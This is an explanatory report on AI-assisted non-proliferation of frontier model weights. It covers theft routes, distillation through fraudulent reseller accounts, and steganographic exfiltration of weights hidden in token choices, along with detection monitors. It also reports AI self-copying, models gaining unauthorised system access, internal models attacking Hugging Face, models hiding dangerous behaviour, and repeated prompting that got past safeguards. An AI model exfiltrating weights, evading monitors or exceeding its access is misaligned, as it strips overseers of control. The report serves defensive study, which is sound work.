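# Using AI systems to stop the unauthorised spread of frontier AI models

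## How AI models spread, and the proposal to have AI systems stop it

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. Some writers on AI governance expect these models to reach people who will use them carelessly or to do harm, and doubt that human security staff and inspectors could prevent this alone. They propose giving much of the work to AI. A company, state or international agency would use its own very capable system to guard models against theft, detect attempts to copy them, search for copies that have got out, and check what rival developers are doing. The full proposal assumes an AGI-level system, meaning one that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, including security, intelligence and inspection work. Nobody runs such an arrangement today, though some of its parts exist. Much depends on who runs the monitoring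 and can act on its findings (the enforcing actor).

### What a copy is

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. The software that runs the model is short by comparison, and much of it is public. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can therefore run the model without its developer. They can also train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

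A frontier AI model costs far more to train than to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its file is three terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk and takes forty minutes to send over a ten-gigabit network link. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 5,000 years to do that many.

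Hardware puts almost no limit on how many copies of a model a person can store, but it does limit how many they can run. To answer even one question, Kimi's three terabytes must be loaded into the fast memory of AI chips, which takes sixteen chips if each holds 192 gigabytes. A service with many customers needs far more. Moonshot reached this limit with an earlier version, Kimi K3. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Smaller models ease the constraint over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

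### Five routes

Theft is the most obvious way for a model to spread. An outsider breaks in, or an employee leaves with the file, and the thief then has the same model as the developer. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for moving weights or other secrets out of a secured system without permission.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights file. The copier sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers until it gains some of the first model's abilities. Ordinary paid access is enough to do this. The second model is only a partial copy. It has its own weights, and often a different size and design, so a search for the original file would miss it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Outsiders also distil developers' models, sometimes in organised campaigns that break the provider's terms.

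A developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the benefits: users can host the model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and some safety research requires the weights. Krywko suggests that publication could also spread Kimi K3 far beyond the computers Moonshot owns and help it compete with American systems. But once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a safeguard. When one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

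In independent development, a second team reaches the same ability with its own chips and data, without obtaining the first team's model. Research papers and researchers who change employers may help the second team.

Lastly, an AI system might copy itself. A system that can access its own weights, or the passwords protecting them, could send the weights to a machine outside its developer's control. This would look much like theft to the security team, but afterwards the copy might not be under anyone's control.

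Theft and self-copying are always unauthorised, and distillation is unauthorised when the provider has forbidden it. Independent development involves no copying, and open release has the owner's consent, however strongly others object. Stopping every unauthorised copy would therefore leave these two routes open, and open release makes the model available to everyone at once. A law or treaty could change the status of open release. The head of an AI safety centre, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI suggested in the policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that states agree to prohibit the release of models with the skill of an expert virologist (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Routes can also be combined. A team can distil part of an ability from a closed model, add its own work and publish the result, after which everyone may lawfully download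 a model that began partly as an unauthorised copy.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

The word "non-proliferation" comes from the 1968 treaty in which states with nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on, and other states promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections, and much of the work is bookkeeping. Inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium at each site, compare the amounts with the declared ones, and ask about anything missing. This works because a bomb needs kilograms of a material that only large plants can make, and because handling the material leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth.

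Writers on AI have borrowed the idea of controlling a scarce input, along with export licences, inventories, site inspections and shared intelligence about suspicious buyers. They have also borrowed a reason for rivals to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States started the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped contain the danger from unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. The United States acted out of self-interest, since neither country gained if the uranium or weapons reached third parties.

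The comparison with nuclear material fails because model weights can be copied. Each copy takes up a few terabytes and contains no scarce material. An inventory can reveal that ten kilograms of uranium have been stolen, but not that a weights file has been copied, because the original is still in place. Weights on a disk emit no radiation, and once encrypted they look like any other encrypted data. Nobody can recall a copy, and it is hard to prove that none remain. When South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, international inspectors could check the records and the material. A government that deleted a model would have no comparable way to show that it had kept no second file.

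Biological weapons are a closer parallel to model weights than nuclear weapons are, because a recipe for a pathogen can't be withdrawn once it is published. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example when they discuss information, but they compare AI chips to uranium, since chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. This division is sensible because nuclear methods can be used to count chips and data centres, which determine who can train a frontier model and who can run one for millions of users. Those methods give little help in finding out who has a copy of the weights.

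### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described an early form of the idea in two 2022 essays. He began with a dilemma facing a company that is close to building extremely powerful AI. If the company deploys the system hastily, the system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers never intended, with catastrophic results. If the company holds back, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield where one mine endangers all the runners.

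He divided those who run AI models into cautious actors, who take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones. The hope is that the cautious actors together always have the power to "contain" the others. Containment can mean stopping them from deploying a misaligned system, or stopping the system from causing a catastrophe once deployed. The cautious actors would probably need powerful AI for this, and if they gave up building it, the incautious ones would end up with the stronger systems.

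The longer essay follows two invented organisations. Magma is a leading AI company that expects to be able to build transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, within a year. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Karnofsky had already used Magma in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, where one intended use of its systems was to help governments and international bodies detect and defend against unaligned AI from less cautious developers. The second organisation, IAIA, is named after the nuclear inspectorate and tracks AI projects, acting to censure or shut down dangerous ones. It might be anything from a private charity to a treaty agency, and its main asset would be a reputation so good that governments follow its advice by default.

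At first, neither Magma nor IAIA has an AI system that is both very powerful and trustworthy. Magma works on alignment, protects its weights, and seeks agreements with competitors to slow the race. IAIA monitors with whatever means it has. In the essay, security at this stage serves two purposes, since the measures that keep thieves out also help contain a system whose aims nobody has yet verified.

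Once Magma has an AI system it can rely on, it uses the system for containment. The system finds and repairs the software flaws that hostile systems would exploit. It also searches the data Magma can see for signs of dangerous AI activity and raises alerts. It helps IAIA check compliance with agreements, such as one that nobody builds a model above a set level of ability without passing set tests. With enough authority, IAIA could require companies to accept "monitor AIs", though Karnofsky conceded that the details might be hard to work out. A state might receive Magma's products only if it let IAIA monitor projects on its territory.

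Karnofsky uses the term "defensive deployment" for the part of the proposal that involves no policing. The cautious actor releases a system only when it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and then releases it quickly and widely. If a dangerous system appears later, the software flaws it could have exploited are already patched, and it has to compete with safe systems of similar ability for money and allies.

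The shorter essay adds that rival projects could agree to let each use its own AI systems to watch the others for signs of danger, with the systems designed to share only the relevant information. Karnofsky gave this idea a single sentence, but it addresses an old problem with inspections. A human expert who walks through a competitor's laboratory cannot help learning how the competitor works. An AI inspector, if both sides could trust it, might report only whether there was a violation.

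Unauthorised copying is a fairly small part of Karnofsky's argument. He was concerned about misaligned AI, whatever its origin, and stolen weights mattered to him because they could put a powerful system in the hands of someone less careful than its builder. He assumed that Magma and IAIA mean well, but said the scheme would still fail if dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even when safe systems had several times their resources. In that case a lead would not be enough, and cautious actors would have to prevent nearly every dangerous deployment.

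### The levers in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their non-proliferation measures at a narrower group, terrorists and small pariah states. They propose three such measures, which they call compute security, information security and AI security. In their scheme, great powers deter each other with the threat of sabotage.

Compute security means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer, and officers would visit the sites to check that the chips are there. A chip can also establish its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points. This is accurate enough to identify most countries, and the chip could shut itself down if it left the permitted one. It might also need periodic cryptographic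 authorisation to keep working, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop.

Information security covers the weights and the research behind them. The paper says it should be strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but calls protection against the most capable states implausible. It says public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because release gives everyone the model, including those most likely to build a biological weapon.

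AI security covers models that the public can use through a developer's service. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and checks the identity of customers who have a legitimate need for hazardous knowledge. AISI's report shows how far this lever depends on the previous one. Filters, monitoring and bans all require the developer to control access to the model, and the developer loses that control once the model is published.

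Very little of this programme needs an AI to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI inspection separately, in the paper's chapter on deterrence between great powers. They describe AI verifiers that would read code and commands inside a data centre and issue a simple verdict on compliance. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and they prefer a machine for reasons of secrecy, much as Karnofsky does in his sketch. The levers still matter to the larger proposal because they would create the licences, location reports and access records that an AI system could check.

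### The lead the argument requires

The case for AI-run non-proliferation depends on four conditions. The enforcing actor must have better AI than the actors it polices. That AI must be safe enough for the role and able to monitor on a scale that people could not. It must also act before dangerous copies are widespread.

Public evidence about the lead comes mostly from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. As of 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93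 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it kept growing because no better open-weight model appeared. Lags at launch for the older releases show no steady trend either. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

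Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, the ability most directly relevant to stealing and guarding models. According to Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure came from a simulated company network of about twenty machines, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about twenty hours. In a December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI judged that the gap had broadly held, because the Kimi model, open since November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated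 networks.

| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

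These numbers probably understate the real lead. Developers may have had stronger models in private before they sold access to them, as Raschka notes. Public test questions can also end up in training data and inflate a model's score. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public data and eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. A smaller error overstates the lead, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested.

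Even after a generous correction, the lead is short by the standard of Karnofsky's story. In it, Magma had at least six months before a competitor could deploy anything comparable. 93 days is about half of that, and the cybersecurity estimates are close to the six-month minimum. The comparison is loose because his scenario involved far more powerful systems. The measured lag also overstates the lead of any single enforcer. It is measured from the best closed model of any company, so only a coalition of the leading developers would have the full lead. One company's lead over its nearest closed rival will usually be shorter.

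An enforcing actor might not need much better models than its opponents if it can run many more copies. A group with a stolen Kimi-sized model and sixteen chips can run one instance of it, while a large developer can use thousands of instances to read logs and test its own defences. That advantage lasts as long as chips stay scarce and countable, which is a reason to take controls on compute seriously even though they can't be used to locate stolen model files.

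### Safety, scale and time

Establishing that a system is safe enough takes time, which shortens a developer's lead. Karnofsky warned that training a model out of visibly dangerous behaviour might teach it to hide the behaviour until humans could no longer stop it, and that a product safe enough to sell may fall well short of what this role demands. A developer that is three months ahead and spends two months testing for hidden aims has one month left. Karnofsky also expected developers to be biased, since each will find it easy to believe that its own systems are safer than other people's.

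There is good evidence that AI can search software at a scale no human team could match. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders looking for software flaws can read the code, but someone running a copied model on private machines need not send data to anyone. More AI labour cannot make up for data that the enforcing actor never receives. AI monitoring is therefore most plausible where it already receives information: on a developer's own network, in customers' queries, in chip records, and at sites that a rival has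 agreed to open.

Project Glasswing is also the nearest thing so far to a test of the timing, and its head start lasted about five months. By September 2026 Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its account calls for some care, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. Epoch AI then reported that the model could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Some observers had already given up on restricting access. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) read a June warning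 from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could confine such abilities to benign users any longer.

Zhipu published its own model, so a perfect guard on Anthropic's servers would not have changed the outcome unless distillation had supplied part of the model's ability. The five months did allow time for repair work, a benefit Karnofsky had anticipated when he wrote that even partial monitoring could gain time. How useful that time is depends on the balance between attack and defence. Knowing about ten thousand flaws helps a good deal if defenders patch them before attackers catch up. Against an engineered pathogen, where one successful attack may be enough, a few months' delay helps only if somebody uses it to build a defence.

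The timing condition is easy to write down. Let *h* be the time for which a developer holds an ability in private, and *g* the lag between its public launch and an open-weight model of equal ability. The enforcing actor needs a time *s* to satisfy itself that its own system is safe, a time *b* to build the monitoring and obtain the authority to use it, and a time *r* to find and stop a given project. Prevention can succeed only if

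*s* + *b* + *r* < *h* + *g*.

The estimates for 2026 put *g* at roughly three to seven months. Outsiders do not know *h*. The largest term on the left may well be *b*, since the nuclear treaty took years to negotiate and then twenty months from its first signatures to enter into force. Most of that work would have to be finished before the dangerous ability exists. Karnofsky similarly wrote in 2022 that efforts towards something like IAIA should arguably have started already, although he did not favour pushing for an actual regulator at that point.

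A thief who steals the weights while the developer is still testing the model in private does not have to wait for *h* or *g* to run out, and may have the ability before the public knows that it exists.

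## Guarding model weights against theft

Leading developers keep strong models private. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot access, so stealing the weights was the only quick way to obtain either one.

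### Where the file sits and how it can leave

A developer has many copies of the weights. Training software saves the unfinished model at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Researchers load the finished model to test and modify it, and backup systems keep further copies. The inference servers that answer customers hold it in their chips' memory. Encryption protects the stored copies, but the chips have to decrypt the weights before calculating with them. Engineers, deployment software and AI agents that write code or run experiments all need to read at least some of these copies.

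A thief can send a copy of the weights out over the network, upload it from an employee's laptop, take it from a backup or carry off the disk. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) adds side channels, which let someone infer secret data from, for example, how long a server takes to reply. It also notes that weights could leave in the traffic to and from customers, which no provider can shut off and which often amounts to hundreds of gigabytes a day.

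Model weights are easier to protect than a list of passwords in one respect, because a transfer of several terabytes stands out in traffic records. But transferring a file the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro over a fast link takes only forty minutes, which leaves little time to investigate. Developers can cap the rate at which machines holding weights send data, so that a theft takes days and can be detected in time to stop it.

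### How well developers protect weights now

In 2024 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts defences into five security levels by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarise the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Attacks that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
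| SL2 | Most opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Theft by criminal syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists eleven of the twelve developers with published safety policies as promising to protect their weights. Actual protection is weaker than the promises suggest. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a company at level 3 can keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

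The ratings come from unnamed people, but they fit what Anthropic has published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it alone, because a developer that paused to build such defences would fall behind less careful ones. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if the required protections were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

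Powerful AI may also arrive before companies can secure it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's systems will automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but the target date for a broad upgrade of its security is 1 July 2027. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) expects defence against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), RAND's researchers doubted that companies could manage it at all without government help. At present, a company that used its best model to police the spread of others probably couldn't stop a determined state from stealing that model.

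### What an AI guard watches

Access logs record which person or program opened the weights, from which machine, and how much data they read. Ordinary security software checks these records against fixed rules. A language model can also assess whether the work order, code change and messages around an access explain it. For example, an engineer speeding up a server has a reason to load the model that runs on it, but not to copy an unreleased model to a new storage account.

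Anthropic plans to apply this kind of reading to all its critical development work. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of that work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". For the most capable systems, its policy recommends controls that bind even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

The volume of records is the best argument for using AI here. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts for safety tests in which its models had reached the open internet, and identified four. Reading the transcripts at one minute each would have taken people about 4,000 working years. At this volume, a detector also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 100,000, reviewers would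 face about 4,800 false alarms alongside the four real cases.

An AI system that guards model weights has to watch AI agents as closely as staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, being tested without cyber safeguards in an environment that a partner had misconfigured, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, announced an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. An agent with such skills could also look for a way to its own weights. The guard may be a model of the same kind, so its own reliability matters too.

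### Hidden data in ordinary answers

A thief who controls an inference server can hide the weights in its answers to customers, even if the developer has blocked every other way of sending data out. Where the model might equally well write "big" or "large", the compromised server writes "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the text and reads off the bits. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography. Filters that search for odd strings or improbable wording can easily miss it, because the text reads normally.

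Rinberg and colleagues' defence, inference verification, relies on an honest server having almost no choice between words such as "big" and "large" in its output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates this noise from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can work out which token the server should have picked.

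A gateway between the server and the outside world logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server draws a random sample from the log and recomputes it with a trusted copy of the model. It feeds each finished answer into the model whole and gets the scores for every position in one pass, which takes several times less compute than generating the answer again. Large discrepancies go to the security team.

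Honest servers also produce small discrepancies. Computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the load on the server. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this happens at about 2 per cent of positions. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data at those positions.

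This puts a ceiling on the leak. For each position *t*, the verifier estimates how likely each token was to win, given the seed and normal rounding error. Let *A*ₜ be the set of tokens whose likelihood is above a chosen threshold. A server that sends only tokens from this set can convey at most log₂|*A*ₜ| bits at that position, and over a whole answer at most

Σₜ log₂|*A*ₜ| bits.

The server can convey no information when only one token is acceptable, and one bit when two are. The verifier classifies a token below the threshold as suspicious if it is among the model's highest-scoring tokens before noise is added, and as dangerous otherwise. With a cut-off at the top eight, a suspicious token carries at most three bits. Defenders can calculate this limit without knowing the thief's code, because it depends only on which tokens the verifier would accept. The limit does vary with the prompts,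 and Rinberg and colleagues concede that a thief might find some that produce more near-ties.

They tested the method on four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could send less than 0.5 per cent of the data otherwise possible, which slows theft at least 200-fold. They give the false-positive rate as below 1 per cent in the abstract and as 0.01 per cent in the body of the paper. If the rate applies to single tokens and errors are independent, about one honest 500-token answer in twenty would contain a false flag at 0.01 per cent, and nearly all would at 1 per cent.

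Checking a random sample of answers is enough to catch a persistent thief. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

### How long a leak takes

The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the hidden outflow per day:

*T* = *S* / *L*.

A thief who smuggles out 10 gigabytes a day can copy a one-terabyte model in 100 days. If verification cuts the outflow 200-fold, to 50 megabytes a day, the same theft takes 20,000 days, or about 55 years. Rinberg and colleagues assume a worse starting point, in which the thief could fill a terabyte of daily traffic with stolen data.

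| Hidden outflow per day | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 day |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days |
| 5 gigabytes (1 terabyte cut 200-fold) | 200 days |
| 50 megabytes (10 gigabytes cut 200-fold) | about 55 years |

A leak that takes 55 years is harmless. One that takes 200 days is close to the upper end of the lag between closed and open-weight models, so the thief would finish about when anyone could download something similar. A thief willing to accept a less precise copy could store each number in four bits instead of sixteen, which would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the 200 days to 50. *L* also has to cover all servers combined, because ten thousand compromised machines could each send a ten-thousandth of the file.

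### From odd tokens to a usable alarm

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how far a server's output departs from the correct output, although its tests involved faulty servers, not thieves. The verifier adds seeded noise to the model's score for each candidate token. It then takes the total for the token it would have picked and subtracts the total for the token the server sent, which gives zero if the tokens are the same. The verifier caps extreme values and averages these gaps over many tokens.

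In tests on three models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell a model from a version of itself compressed to four bits, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Subtler faults took thousands of tokens to detect. When the server and the verifier ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on different types of chip, the method could no longer reliably detect the smallest faults. The tests did not include speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up inference in which a small model drafts text for a large one.

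A variant compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect the compressed model from only two tokens. On its own, it is little use against hidden data, because a server could write any text and then compute matching records for it.

A security team also needs to know when to act. Rinberg and colleagues left that choice to whoever deploys the system. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, and it raised a false alarm on every honest stream of 250 answers.

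Their replacement collects evidence across answers. Let *A* be 1 if an answer contains a wrong token at a position where the right one had won by a wide margin, and 0 if not. Let *q* be a cautious estimate of how often honest answers do this. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where λ is a stake that the monitor fixes from earlier answers. Honest traffic does not make the evidence grow on average. An alarm at 200, on the average of seven such tallies with different margins, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This holds only while the prompts and the serving software stay like those used for calibration.

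The new monitor caught the same thief in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, without a false alarm. A thief who knew the seed could use only near-ties, which made the theft harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always detected a leak of 0.0258 bits per token within 250 answers, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never detected a leak of 0.0304 bits per token.

At four bytes per token, a terabyte of daily text is 250 billion tokens. If each token leaks 0.0304 bits, the total is just under one gigabyte a day, and a one-terabyte model would take almost three years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or seventeen long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that slow leaks of small secrets will get through, and one such secret might be the key to a store of weights.

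The scheme assumes that the log is complete, that the verification server can be trusted, and that the thief can neither predict the sample nor choose the seeds. It limits how much a thief can smuggle out through the model's responses, the one channel that has to stay open. It does not protect against stolen disks, copied backups, laptops, side channels or an employee who is allowed to read the file. It can't prevent distillation either, because that uses genuine model outputs, which pass every check. Anthropic is exploring "provable inference" as one of its long-range security projects. The company is sceptical that isolated networks, which would block many of the other routes for theft, are feasible in the next year or two.

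### Finding the flaws before the thief does

Some attackers break in through software flaws, so a developer can also protect its weights by finding and fixing those flaws first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest trial of this so far. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that by June 2026 the project had grown to about 150 organisations, including Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in more than 15 countries. Its model, Claude Mythos Preview, found previously unknown flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. Repair soon became the bottleneck because people still had to fix the flaws and distribute the fixes.

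Defenders may have the advantage because they have the source code and, in Glasswing, had the model first. Once a flaw is fixed, it stays fixed for everyone who installs the update. A developer guarding weights is better placed than most defenders because it can update its own machines at once, while a hospital may run old software for years.

Attackers are getting the same tools. In May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of criminals using AI to find an unknown flaw and build a working attack on it, which they used to get around two-factor authentication. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). An intruder would still have more to do to reach the weights, but the case shows how few people an attempt now needs. In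 its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) considers new exploits less of a risk than attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an operation.

A simple model shows what the balance depends on. Suppose a system has *N* serious flaws, defenders leave a share *u* of them unrepaired, and an attacker finds any given flaw with probability *a*. If one flaw is enough to get in, the chance that the attacker finds no way in is

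(1 − *au*)ᴺ.

If a system has 100 flaws, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unrepaired and a 20 per cent chance of being found by a thief, the chance that the thief finds no unrepaired flaw is about 37 per cent. Cutting the chance that a flaw is unrepaired to 1 per cent raises this to 82 per cent. If better AI then doubles the thief's chance of finding each flaw, defenders have to halve the chance that it is unrepaired to keep the same level of protection. Finding flaws therefore helps defenders little unless they repair them as fast as they find them. Several layers of defence improve the odds, because the thief then needs a working flaw in each.

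For model weights, the defenders' advantage looks real but limited. AI-assisted repair should work best against outsiders who break in through software flaws. States can also bribe an employee, tamper with equipment or enter a building, which software patches cannot prevent. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for its own defence from April 2026 at the latest, yet the December reviews put the company at or below level 3 on RAND's scale. That scale covers physical as well as digital theft, so better software alone could not have moved the company to level 4.

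## Detecting attempts to copy a model through paid access

To detect distillation, a developer that sells access to its model must work out how its customers intend to use the model's answers. Leading developers already use AI to do this on live traffic, so this part of the non-proliferation proposal has been tried in practice.

Distillation spreads dangerous abilities because it can copy what a model can do without copying its safeguards. The distillation chapter of Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes the company's own experiments, in which a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the answers used to train it had little to do with either subject. General reasoning ability carries over and helps with everything, so a developer can't keep dangerous abilities from being copied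 just by refusing dangerous questions.

### From resold accounts to training data

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but a Chinese laboratory can get Claude's answers through a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes resellers that spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts, some on Anthropic's own service and some on cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

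Resellers of this kind, known as "transfer stations", open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. They also use stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program call a model, so some of their traffic appears to come from a legitimate company.

The copier then sends requests aimed at a particular ability. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but a copier sends tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of accounts.

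The simplest way to use the answers is supervised fine-tuning, in which the second model learns to reproduce them. The copier can also ask the stronger model to write exercises for the second model to practise by trial and error, or to mark the second model's attempts. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, adds a more elaborate method. The copier trains a separate program to tell the two models' answers apart, then trains the second model until the program can no longer do so.

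Copiers most want the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Most developers hide the trace and show customers a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained copies of one student model on different material, those given exact traces of coding and security work outperformed those given summaries. Copiers therefore work hard to make models reveal the hidden text. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

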